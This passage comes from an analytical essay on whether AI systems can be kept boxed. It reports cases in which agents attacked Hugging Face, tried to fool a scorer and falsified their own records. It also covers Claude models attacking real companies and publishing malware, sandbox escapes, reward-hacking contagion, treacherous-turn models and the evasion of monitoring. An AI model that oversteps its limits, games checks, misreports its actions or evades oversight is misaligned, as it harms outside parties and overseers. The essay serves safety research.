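But the agents had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym, and they believed an automatic scorer would check the record of each run to see how the agent had got its flag. They called an agent "poisoned" if it had already seen its flag illegitimately. They set out to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it, and hoped to find clues in Hugging Face's private data.

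The agents were wrong about the scorer. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never put that check into its version of the test, so the agents could have got full marks without the attack by submitting the flags they already had.

METR used AI agents to label the reasons that 100 of the attackers wrote down when they joined during the busiest hour. An attacker could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining the attack | Attackers out of 100 |
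|---|---|
| To learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| To find a solution or records of other attempts | 89 |
| To obtain shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
| To explore whatever turned up | 44 |
| To carry out an assignment or a share of the work | 25 |
| To reset the target program | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

About 60 of the 100 agents were mainly trying to understand the scorer. Many had no clear idea how Hugging Face would help with that. The agent that first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers hoped the records there might contain something new, and added that it could "help broader ecosystem", apparently meaning the other agents.

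### Agents that gave up their own score

Some agents risked or gave up their own result to help the others. An agent stopped running once it had submitted its answer, so it could not watch the scorer run. Some therefore volunteered to end their runs early in ways that would let the others learn from what happened next. Recruiters looked for volunteers that were poisoned or had little working time left, and sometimes pressed them hard to keep their promises.

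One agent with a lot of time left hesitated, then reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Another planned a risky experiment of this kind but called it off. It estimated a less than 5% chance that the experiment would help and perhaps a more than 20% risk to its own task.

An agent maximizing its own score could have made both decisions, since a poisoned agent believes it has little to lose. But such an agent would also leave the shared work to others while it concentrated on its own task, and METR saw no such free-riding. Agents usually shared what they found without any clear benefit to themselves, and they very rarely offered help in exchange for help.

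OpenAI has a simpler explanation for the cooperation. It trains its models to work together through an official tool, and it believes they carried the habit over to channels they improvised. In its training records, OpenAI found agents that left notes in shared systems, often as a memory aid, and others that saw the notes and inferred that other agents were present. A heuristic system with a routine for helping fellow agents would behave like this even if helping lowered its own score.

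Many of the attackers recognized that the attack was outside their task. One wrote that it was out of scope, but that it should continue because its task was impossible and its peers were taking part. At least one agent refused to join. Another asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset to request access. The agent that had found the Hugging Face passwords vetoed the email because it would manipulate a real person, and the agent that had asked did not send it. It is hard to see what single quantity an agent could be maximizing if it breaks into a company's servers but won't email someone to request access.

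Some of the agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions. At least 20% of those whose transcripts METR examined showed a clear interest in this, and about 7% managed to falsify small parts as an experiment. In the cases METR saw, they wanted to fool the automatic scorer. METR found only rare and weak signs that they wanted to deceive people, and the clearest examples involved Hugging Face, such as a malicious change to its code with a harmless-looking description. A handful of agents considered alerting a human, but none did.

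### How far to trust the stated reasons

OpenAI chose the dates of METR's investigation, agreed the seven questions with the investigators, and could remove non-public information from METR's report, although METR states that any important removals are marked. Three investigators spent six days at the company. They could not run the research model that had done most of the damage, and they didn't study how its training had produced the behaviour or whether it would have done something worse.

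The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, so they left much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. METR found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and warns that its summaries may be too charitable. The investigators also had no time to check the labels in the table closely. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) points out that OpenAI has not published the exact prompt, so outsiders can't judge how much its wording contributed. But METR says the instructions allowed the agents to exploit only the intended flaw.

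The evidence for the size of the message board is stronger than the evidence for why agents joined the attack. Investigators could trace messages to the agents that wrote them, but an agent's written reasoning may leave out what actually led it to act. Anthropic had to correct itself on this point.

### Doors that were already open

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its own hacking tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents, across six runs, in which Claude models got into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet open, so the models did not have to break out of anything. The incidents are better evidence that people make mistakes when building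 boxes than that models can escape a well-built one.

The three models behaved differently when their targets began to look real. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that happened to share the fictional target's name, and continued after recognizing that the company was real. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry, and 15 real systems installed it. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it realized that the company had nothing to do with the exercise.

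Mythos 5 came close to the behaviour that Omohundro predicted. It needed an account to publish its package, an email address to open the account, and a phone number to get the email address. It looked for money to pay for the phone number, and when that failed it found a free email service. Money was useful only as a step towards the flag, and there is no sign that the model kept looking for it once it had a free alternative. Instrumental reasoning can therefore lead an agent to seek resources without leading it to seek as many as possible.

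In July, Anthropic said the attacks happened largely because Claude believed everything it encountered was part of the simulation. In a later, fuller assessment, Anthropic writes that it should not have made such strong claims based solely on what Claude said it believed. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, the company had found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abort its task. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

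Anthropic's researchers restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the transcript and edited the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the environment was real, the model became more willing to acknowledge that it might do real harm, but mostly continued. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing, and that it was reckless in pursuit of its task.

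When the researchers did the same with the internal research model, it kept attacking on most of the new runs, so its decision to stop the first time may have been luck. This behavior resembles that of an incoherent system, which attacks on one occasion and stops on another though nothing important has changed. But a system with one fixed goal could also behave this way if it reached different beliefs about its surroundings on different runs.

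Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task in any of the incidents, no coordination between agents and no attempt to evade oversight. It later reported similarly that Claude Mythos 5.1 misbehaved in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, and that this misbehaviour was aimed at completing the user's task. An outside tester also saw the model use a weakness in its sandbox to read files it was not supposed to reach, which Anthropic rated as a minor incident.

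Models can also overstep when they have no sandbox to escape. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorized actions there.

### One escape to order and one without a use

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, reports that a tester told an early version of the model to try to escape a secured sandbox and to send a message if it succeeded. The model did both, then posted details of its method on several obscure public websites without being asked. Since the tester supplied the motive, the escape supports only the ability premise. SandboxEscapeBench, a benchmark that also instructs models to break out, has shown that leading models can escape common types of sandbox that contain known weaknesses.

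The extra posts are harder to explain, because the model had already carried out its instructions when it made them. Either a habit of demonstrating success or a misunderstanding of what the tester wanted would account for them.

ROME is the case that least resembles an attempt to finish a task. Researchers at Alibaba were training this coding agent through trial and error when it opened a connection to an outside computer and used some of the company's processors to mine cryptocurrency, neither of which its tasks required. The researchers described this as a side effect of training an agent to use tools on its own.

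Computing power and money are useful for almost any goal, so ROME could count as evidence for Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, but only if the agent had some further use for the money, which its developers did not show. Language models also learn from text in which people use idle processors to mine cryptocurrency, and an agent that had only picked up this practice would behave the same way.

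### A score or a habit?

The agents that escaped may have been maximizing something narrow, their score on the current task, or they may have been following routines learned in training, trying one approach after another until something worked.

The attack on Hugging Face is the best evidence for the score reading. The agents already had their flags, and a routine that stops when it has an answer would have stopped there. They kept working because they thought the scorer would reject the answer. They were also flexible about means, and hundreds of them dropped other projects within hours when Hugging Face began to look more promising. Some compared probabilities before acting, including the agent that called off its risky experiment.

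The agents' false belief about the scorer isn't evidence against their being maximizers, because a maximizer acts on the beliefs it has. The word "utility" in an agent's reasoning is only weak evidence that it was one, because a language model trained on a lot of decision theory can write down a utility calculation without using it to decide.

The evidence for trained persistence comes mainly from events before the attack. In May 2026, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent in training an impossible spreadsheet task, which depended on files the agent couldn't reach. The agent kept looking for a solution and tried to break into the shared software service. Four days later, another agent that needed a missing file left a note on the service asking others to upload it.

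Training sometimes rewarded agents for getting around restrictions. OpenAI describes an agent that had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a reward. Another agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the site had no way to set one. The agent searched until it found a way to take control of the machine, then changed the time there. This is reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. Over the part of one training run that OpenAI examined, the agents probed systems outside their task more and more often.

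An agent can hack rewards during training without wanting reward. Training strengthens whatever behaviour came before a reward, and the agent may later repeat that behaviour where it has nothing to gain. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test that OpenAI was using to measure them, not to train them. Yudkowsky and Grognor's example of taste buds works the same way.

Researchers could help distinguish the two readings by giving agents an impossible task and varying the odds that a forbidden route will raise their score, or the penalty for trying it. A score maximizer should stop once the expected loss exceeds the expected gain, while an agent with the obstacle routine should keep trying. The evidence so far is mixed. One agent weighed the risk and withdrew, but others disabled their own runs in experiments that had little chance of success, although some of them may have thought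 they had nothing to lose.

It seems most likely that the agents reasoned about the score, often well, but that habits of persistence and cooperation also influenced which options they considered and when they stopped. That would fit Hägele and colleagues' point that language models act as optimizers only to the extent that training makes them optimizers.

### The same test with other instructions

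After the attack, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model working on ExploitGym breaks into systems outside its task. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that this tendency can fall more than 100-fold when the model runs with the instructions and surrounding software that customers get. Those instructions encourage the model to stay within bounds and avoid harm.

In the invented example of 20,000 independent agents, a 100-fold drop in each agent's chance of finding a way out, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million, lowers the chance that at least one gets out from about 86% to about 2%. But if a company ran 2 million of these agents, the chance would again be about 86%.

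A few lines of instructions should not have this effect on a maximizer with a fixed utility function over the state of the world. They might make it more careful, but they would not change its goal. They could easily change the behaviour of a system whose routines depend on the situation, and could also change that of a score maximizer that took them as a sign of what the scorer would accept. The result is therefore evidence against a fixed goal about the world, but it does not show whether the agents were maximizing a score or following habits.

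Changes in training also seem to matter. Anthropic built tests that recreate parts of these incidents, including tasks that a model can complete only by probing or breaking the boundary of its sandbox. Of the models tested, Mythos 5 was the most prone to leave the sandbox or act against outsiders. Anthropic also found that more alignment training, which is meant to make a model behave as its developers intend, reduced the kind of biased reading of evidence that Mythos 5 had shown.

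Anthropic simulated the incident with the malicious package and found that Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that they were in a simulation, so Anthropic is cautious about how far the result applies to the real world.

In the disagreement between Thorstad and Tarsney about default tendencies, these figures support Thorstad's view that training can steer a system away from bad behaviour. But Tarsney required developers to be confident of this before they first deploy a system, and Anthropic admits that its pre-release checks gave no warning of misalignment this severe.

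### A motive that ends with the task

Neither reading requires a lasting goal about the world. An agent pursuing a high score on one task has no goal left once it submits its answer, and a routine for getting around obstacles does nothing when there are no obstacles. The motive premise requires the system to try to get out at some point, and a goal that lasts a few hours is enough for that.

Omohundro expected advanced AI systems to protect their own existence, yet the volunteers on the message board agreed to end their runs. One agent approved another's risky experiment only on condition that the other accept "permadeath". This doesn't refute Omohundro, since Russell's coffee machine would have a reason to switch itself off if that got the coffee fetched. But it means that a drive for survival can be weak or absent in agents that break out of their boxes.

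An agent whose motive ends with its task is less dangerous in some ways. It has no reason to keep gathering power afterward, and it may never try to leave the box if it can do the task inside. But it can still do a lot of harm while working on the task. The agents took passwords and private data from a company that had no part in their exam, and hardly any of them held back because the company was uninvolved.

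The effects of an escape can also outlast its motive, without any agent having to plan that far ahead. On July 19, six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended, agents running on a different OpenAI model found keys and code that the earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access to the shared software service. They then used that access to take control of part of OpenAI's own infrastructure.

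## Would an incoherent system be caught before it got out?

Keepers would probably catch an incoherent system before it got out if they noticed a reasonable fraction of its failed attempts and fixed the weaknesses each one revealed. A system that attacks on one occasion and stops on the next can't wait for the moment when an attempt is most likely to work. In practice, though, keepers often miss the failures or don't act on them.

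### The treacherous turn

The best-known statement of the concealment premise is in *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from *Superintelligence*. Bostrom imagines decades in which AI systems cause occasional accidents, such as a driverless truck that hits oncoming traffic. Better systems cause fewer accidents, so people conclude that a smarter AI is a safer one. A research group then tests a promising general AI in a sandbox. It behaves well, and even better as its intelligence grows, so the researchers let it out.

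Bostrom describes a "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while it is weak, then strikes once it is strong enough and begins to reshape the world to suit its own values. If he is right, good behaviour in a box is poor evidence of safety, because a safe AI and a patient, dangerous one would behave the same way there.

In the simplest version, the AI cooperates so that it survives and can build up its strength. Bostrom adds two others. In one, an AI might accept being shut down if it expects its programmers to give the next system a similar utility function. It could then malfunction in a reassuring way, so that the engineers who study the failure trust its successor too much. In the other, the AI is sincere at first. Its goal is to make its project's sponsor happy, and it gives helpful answers and earns money until it is intelligent enough to realize that implanting electrodes in the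 sponsor's brain would work better.

All three versions need a goal that stays the same from one occasion to the next. An AI that holds back gives up a small chance now for a better one later, which is worthwhile only if the later AI wants the same thing. In the version with the malfunction, the goal has to carry over to a different AI. This condition is harder for language models to meet, because they run as many separate copies that mostly share no memory, and each copy has to decide for itself to hold back.

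Suppose keepers test a system 1,000 times. If an incoherent system makes a visible escape attempt in 1% of its runs, whatever the circumstances, its chance of passing every test is 0.99^1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. A system that is trying to hide has to be far more reliable. To have a 90% chance of passing every test, it can slip in no more than about 1 in 10,000 runs.

A maximizer might manage that, and so might a satisficer with a lasting goal. Some agents wouldn't have to hide anything. *Treacherous Turn*, a post on an AI alignment research forum, points out that a weak agent may cooperate because trade is its best way to get what it wants, then stop once it can take things by force. Similarly, the puzzle-solving AI with a capped utility function tries to escape only when its chance of success is above 83%, so it has no reason to make clumsy early attempts that its keepers would see.

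A heuristic system can produce the same surprise without having a goal. Suppose its routine for getting around obstacles starts only when it can't do a task honestly, and its testers give it only tasks it can do honestly. It will pass every test and may then attack its sandbox in its first week of real work. Adding some tasks it can't do honestly would expose this routine, but not an AI that was waiting for a better opportunity.

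### A race between escape and detection

An incoherent system makes its attempts whether or not the moment is good. Let each attempt succeed with probability s, and let the keepers notice each failure with probability d. The first attempt ends in escape with probability s. With probability (1 − s)d, it fails and the keepers notice. Otherwise nobody learns anything, and the next attempt starts from the same position. The chance that an escape comes before any detection is therefore

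P(escape first) = s / (s + (1 − s)d)

With s = 1%, this is about 17% if the keepers notice one failure in 20, and about 2% if they notice half. The table gives the result for other values of s. Its last row could describe a system that waits to try until it has a 90% chance of success.

| Chance that an attempt succeeds | Escape comes first if keepers notice 5% of failures | Escape comes first if keepers notice 50% of failures |
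|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 17% | 2% |
| 10% | 69% | 18% |
| 90% | 99% | 95% |

Better monitoring of failed attempts helps a great deal against clumsy attempts but very little against well-timed ones, which seldom fail. The concealment premise therefore matters a lot to the case against boxing. How often a system tries to escape does not affect its chance of getting out before it is caught. A system that tries in one run out of 1,000 just takes longer to escape or be caught than one that tries in every run.

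The number of runs does matter if nobody is watching. Suppose one run in 1,000 includes an attempt and 1% of attempts succeed, so the risk of an escape is 1 in 100,000 per run. The chance of at least one escape in 100,000 independent runs is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)^100,000 ≈ 63%

Those runs include about 100 attempts, nearly all of which fail. Keepers who notice 5% of failures would notice about five. If they fully repair the box after the first failure they notice, the chance of an escape falls from 63% to about 17%. If they notice half of the failures, it falls to about 2%.

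These figures assume that attempts are independent, that s and d stay constant, and that a noticed failure immediately leads to a fix that prevents all later escapes. The last assumption is optimistic. If the system makes another 100 attempts while the keepers work out what a warning means, the chance of an escape rises from 2% to about 64%, even with d = 50%. If each fix is immediate but closes only one hole, the system can try the next one, again with a 2% chance of escaping before a failure is noticed. Over ten holes, the chance of at least one escape is about 18%.

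### How consistent are language models?

Language models show some of the consistency that a treacherous turn would need, but the evidence is mixed. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) proposed the "hot mess" theory that agents tend to become less coherent as they become more intelligent, because acting only to maximize one utility function is a very strong constraint that is harder for a more complex system to satisfy. In an accompanying survey, one group of people ranked animals, well-known humans, organizations and AI models by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence. Entities that seemed more intelligent to the first group seemed less coherent to the second. These rankings are only impressions, and people may notice more inconsistency in clever entities because those entities do more things.

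Hägele and colleagues tested the idea on language models, using their division of error into bias and variance. They gave questions on science, programming and safety to models including Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, generally running each question at least 30 times. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. This isn't only because harder questions take longer. On the same question, longer attempts were much less consistent than shorter ones, although about equally accurate. Sonnet 4 answered a question about being disconnected differently almost every time.

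Larger models in the Qwen3 family were more consistent on easy questions but tended to be less consistent on the hardest ones, though this second trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained networks of several sizes to imitate an optimizer, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, meaning they learned the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably. The researchers predict that advanced AI will sometimes cause something like industrial accidents, and is less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently.

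A forum post titled *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that the share of error due to variance doesn't measure the size of the error. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 makes very small errors, but it counts as highly incoherent because almost all of its error is variance. By the same measure, a rock is extremely coherent. The post also argues that the paper more or less assumes AIs won't deceive on purpose. This is a serious gap for boxing, because an AI that answered every test question correctly in order to be released would have no error to measure.

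Other evidence suggests that language models become more coherent as they grow. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues had 23 models choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. If a model chose at random, a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would form a cycle like the one in the money-pump argument. In the largest models, fewer than 1% did. A single utility function also fitted the choices of larger models better. When the largest models answered open-ended questions, they named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

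Larger models were also more averse to futures in which their own preferences had been reversed. An agent with that aversion has a reason to hide its preferences from people who might retrain it. Mazeika and colleagues add that their results don't show current models actively resisting such changes.

Newer studies suggest that this coherence is shallower than it looks. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, took outcomes from the earlier list and made seven versions of each, from the least to the most desirable. When each version is compared with the same alternative, a model should choose a better version at least as often as a worse one. Across 16 model set-ups, only 59.5% of the seven-version sequences followed this rule throughout, although the models ordered two versions correctly 97% of the time when they saw them side by side. The test is strict, since a single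 dip from 50% to 48% fails a sequence, and most sequences did show a clear overall trend. In the GPT-5.4 family, reasoning improved the score at every size, but the full-size model with reasoning still scored lower than GPT-5.4 Mini with reasoning (58.6% against 74.3%).

Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, varied the task in which a model made its choice, such as writing a news article, a school essay or a Reddit post. The broad ranking of outcomes stayed the same, but the rates at which models traded one outcome for another, such as lives in one region for lives in another, shifted by a median factor of 2.47. Repeating a query can also change the answer. In *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026), two models gave inconsistent answers to over half of the queries across five identical runs of a subjective task, picking emojis for tweets.

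A plan to behave well in one task and attack in another would have to persist through these shifts, so separate copies are less likely to all form such a plan independently. But the shifts also make tests less informative, since a model that shows restraint while writing an essay may not show it while managing a server.

Concealment requires a model to pass up one opportunity for a better one later, and none of these studies measures whether a model will do that. Developers' own assessments come closer. Anthropic wrote that it did not believe Claude Mythos Preview had dangerous coherent goals, but it had seen the model willing to take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks, and earlier versions had in rare cases actively obscured what they were doing. METR (2026), reviewing Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, summarizes the company's broader claim that any model it trains by its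 standard practices in the near future is relatively unlikely to have such goals.

People can give a system a stable goal by writing it into the instructions that every copy receives, so the system doesn't have to supply its own. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) discusses earlier safety tests in which models used blackmail, sabotaged oversight or copied themselves to another server to preserve a goal the testers had assigned. Copies with the same instructions start with the same goal, even if their other preferences vary from run to run. A company that tells thousands of agents to pursue one objective for months could provide the stability the models lack.

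### Tests that a system recognizes

Keepers can learn from a failed attempt only if the system makes it while they are watching. Suppose the system that makes attempts in 1% of its runs recognizes nine tests out of ten and holds back whenever it does. It then makes attempts in only 0.1% of test runs, and its chance of getting through 1,000 tests without making any rises from 1 in 23,000 to about 37%.

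An incoherent system could seem to be planning a treacherous turn, behaving well in tests and badly after release, when it is only following a learned routine. Developers reward good conduct in training and check for it in tests, so a system may learn to behave well only in settings that resemble those. Its copies could all behave this way without a common plan if they respond to the same cues.

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 argues that the model could not undermine the company's assessment. In making this case, the report discusses awareness of being evaluated and cites the model's limited reliability on complex tasks, so Anthropic treats a form of inconsistency as a safeguard.

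A system can also behave worse because it suspects a test, as with the newer Claude models that took a harmful action only after recognizing that they were in a simulation. A test that a model recognizes can therefore raise a false alarm as well as give false reassurance. Developers also have less evidence to work with than they used to, because newer models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning.

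### Warnings that lead nowhere

A visible failure helps only if somebody notices it and acts on it. OpenAI's agents were leaving notes on the shared software service in May 2026, well before the July attack on Hugging Face, and Anthropic did not find its January incident until August.

An incoherent system's failures are easy to dismiss because they look like ordinary faults. Hägele and colleagues note that rerunning the model often fixes such a failure. An engineer who sees an agent attack its sandbox for no clear reason may rerun it, get a normal result and move on, leaving the hole in the sandbox open for a later run.

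False alarms add to the problem. In the example with 100 attempts in 100,000 runs, suppose a monitor catches half of the failed attempts but raises an alarm in 1% of the harmless runs. It produces about 1,000 false alarms and 50 real ones, so about one alarm in 21 is real. If tired reviewers wrongly dismiss nine out of ten real alarms, the share of failed attempts that anyone acts on drops from 50% to 5%, and the chance that an escape happens before anyone acts on a failed attempt rises from 2% to 17%.

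Some agents run with no monitor. *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi's commentary on a report Anthropic published in August 2026, lists a case of unmonitored and unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources. There, d is zero and the formula gives 1, so even a very clumsy system will eventually get out before anyone notices if it keeps trying and has any chance of success.

### Agents that copy one another

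The formula also assumes that one attempt has no effect on the next, which may be wrong when agents can see one another's work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents to study how cheating spreads. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade the agent to write code that targeted the test, and told it to stop and explain if it couldn't complete the task.

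When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Vaid traced the higher rate to a sentence telling the teams that code which passed the visible tests would be accepted. Once the record showed a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it also cheated.

Catching the cheat did not stop it from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected almost every cheat, but 34% of the agents that then saw the cheat in the record still cheated. Vaid suggests that agents treat the label "accepted" as permission, but also that the record shows them how to cheat. A rejected cheat still contains code that passes the faulty test. Warnings from honest agents in the team chat worked much better, though mainly if they came before the system had accepted the cheat. After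 a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat and 82% copied an accepted one.

A failed attempt to escape a box can therefore help later attempts if the keepers leave a record of it where other agents can read it. Suppose agents that learn from earlier failures succeed 5% of the time instead of 1%. If the keepers notice 5% of failures, the chance that an agent escapes before they notice one rises from 17% to 51%.

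Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. On the first problem, 11% of agents cheated in the round after the planted cheat and 30% did three rounds later. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The agents did not keep a common aim, though an observer might take this for a conspiracy. On the second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

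Another experiment tested how long the influence lasts. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem later in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, it cheated 39% of the time. So the influence depended mostly on what was still in the conversation. Copying can make many agents act together without the lasting goal that a treacherous turn needs, but it also makes them act early and often, which gives attentive keepers more to notice.

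Most of these experiments used a single OpenAI model, and all of them involved cheating on programming exercises, which is a much smaller step than breaking out of a sandbox. Models also behave differently. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, but Vaid cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

Copying may have contributed to the attack on Hugging Face, where some agents gave their peers' participation as a reason to join. Redwood Research suggests that training models to work with helper agents may have taught them to imitate peers and comply with their requests, even when those peers misbehave. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* expresses more doubt about how strongly the behaviour spread. Agents were unlikely to find the message board unless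 they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the board may mainly have helped them justify what they were doing anyway.

Agents can also raise the alarm. The technology site tbreak describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which a way to fool an automatic grader spread through a group of agents writing proofs. The exploit helped them clear the remaining 34 problems in 27 minutes. About 24% of the agents objected by checking the fake proofs, warning others or filing complaints, but they had no means of stopping it, so quick detection didn't lead to a fix.

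### Is one escape enough?

Much of the reason to accept the single-failure premise is that a system might conceal its intentions until it can win. Such a system chooses when to get out and may have a plan for what to do next, whereas an incoherent system gets out at a more or less random time and may then do something unrelated.

Suppose a catastrophe requires 500 steps in the right order. A system with a 99% chance of staying on course at each step completes them all only 0.7% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it does so 61% of the time, so a small gain in consistency matters a lot. Hägele and colleagues point out that variance usually builds up over a series of actions unless something corrects it. They reduced it on exam questions by averaging many answers, but an agent in the outside world often can't undo an action and try again. Agents that check one another's work might still correct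 many of their errors.

Several AI systems escaped in 2026 without causing a catastrophe, and their developers were able to investigate and make changes. These cases are weak evidence against Yampolskiy and Spellchecker's premise that one escape is enough for disaster, because the premise is only about general AI.

Some irreversible harms also take only a few steps, such as destroying the only copy of important records or publishing instructions for a weapon. A system can cause them by accident, and the risk grows with the number of escapes. If each run has a 1 in 100,000 chance of escape and one escape in 1,000 leads to irreversible harm, then 100,000 runs carry a risk of about 0.1%. With 10 million runs and no repairs in between, about 100 escapes are likely, and the risk is almost 10%.

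## Is a maximizer sometimes easier to box than an incoherent system?

A maximizer is easier to box than an incoherent system if its operators know its objective and can ensure that it gains nothing by escaping. This is why Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom thought most control methods work better on an AI with a utility function. Utility indifference, the boxed myopic agent and the counterfactual oracle are all meant to remove the AI's reason to resist or escape. They depend on the AI acting only when it has something to gain, and a system that runs on habits may not behave that way.

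### Compensation for being switched off

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines an AI whose motives nobody fully understands, with explosives beside it and a person holding the detonator. An AI that planned to turn on its keepers would first take control of the detonator or the person. Armstrong proposes editing the AI's utility function so that it values being blown up exactly as much as surviving.

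Let X be a random event, such as a quantum measurement, that sets off the explosives if the result is 1. In worlds where the result is 0, the AI keeps its original utility function u. In worlds where the result is 1, it uses

v = u − U(X = 1) + U(X = 0)

where each U is the average utility the AI expects from that result, given everything that has happened so far. The correction replaces the average value of an explosion with the average value of survival. Armstrong proves that the AI's decisions before the event are then the same however likely the explosion is. The designers have to be able to edit u, but they don't have to understand it.

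Suppose an AI will solve 100 puzzles if it keeps running and none if its keepers press the off switch, which they will do with probability 0.5. It can disable the switch, but it will then solve only 90 puzzles. Leaving the switch alone is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50 and disabling it is worth 90, so a maximizer disables it. If shutdown counts as 100 puzzles, leaving the switch alone is worth 100, so the maximizer doesn't disable it.

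The compensation has to be accurate. If shutdown counts as only 70 puzzles, leaving the switch alone is worth 85, and the maximizer disables it every time. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) proves that an agent has a reason to prevent its shutdown if the compensation is too low, and a reason to cause it if the compensation is too high, perhaps by doing harm to alarm its programmers. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein, 2024) makes use of the second tendency, since an AI whose goal is to be shut down would press its own off switch if it escaped and could reach it.

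Soares and colleagues also examine a version that recalculates the compensation after each action, and find two flaws. The agent won't give up even a little utility to make the machines it builds obey the off switch. It also has a reason to arrange its own shutdown when it is unlucky. Suppose it gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it only watches the toss, its expected utility is 5. If it builds an arm that presses the switch on tails, it keeps running only after heads, so the compensation for shutdown rises to 10 and the plan is worth 10.

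*Human Control* (2023) lists conditions under which utility indifference works, including that people stay vigilant and that the agent can still obey a shutdown instruction whatever it did earlier. Even then, it finds only a weak guarantee. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) notes that an exactly indifferent agent may have no basis for choosing. If disabling the switch carried no penalty, both options would be worth 100.

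An AI that is indifferent to shutdown may still want to leave its box. Without indifference, the AI that could solve 100 puzzles in its box and a million outside tried to escape only if its chance of success was above 1 in 10,000. If it values shutdown after a failed attempt as much as solving those 100 puzzles, it loses nothing by failing, so it tries however small the chance. But it also has no reason to make the attempt hard to stop. Armstrong expects such an AI to leave the detonator alone, because a simpler plan is less likely to fail. Utility indifference therefore weakens the concealment premise but may strengthen the motive premise.

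### An agent that works for one episode

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter tried to remove the motive itself. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, describe a boxed myopic agent, BoMAI, which runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and at each step the operator types a reply and gives it a reward between 0 and 1. An episode has m steps, numbered from 0. At step j, the agent chooses the plan with the highest expected total of the rewards still to come in that episode:

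V = E[r_j + r_(j+1) + … + r_(m−1)]

If the operator presses the button to open the door, the computer first sets the reward for every remaining step to 0, which ends the episode. The operator can then leave with the agent's answers.

Suppose an episode has ten steps, good work earns a reward of 0.8 at each step, and the episode ends if the operator leaves. Working to the end earns 8, while talking the operator into leaving after four steps earns 3.2. Nothing the operator does outside can add to either total, so an AI that maximizes its total reward for the episode has no use for a helper outside.

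But the agent has to learn how its world works, and it could learn the wrong theory. It might come to believe that its reward is whatever number is in the computer's memory, and that it could trick the operator into getting someone to change that number later. Cohen and colleagues therefore make the agent favour theories that need little memory to predict an episode. A theory in which the outside world is frozen until the door opens should need less memory than one that tracks events there.

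Their safety theorem concerns "benign" theories, in which the agent's actions can't affect the current episode's rewards through the outside world. As the penalty on memory increases, the probability that the agent always plans with a benign theory from some episode onwards approaches 1. A separate theorem shows that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor who chooses its actions in some of the early episodes.

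The safety theorem assumes that:

- the agent considers the true theory of the world among its candidates;
- any sufficiently accurate theory that isn't benign needs more memory than the true one;
- no information leaves the room while the door is closed;
- nobody tampers with the computer.

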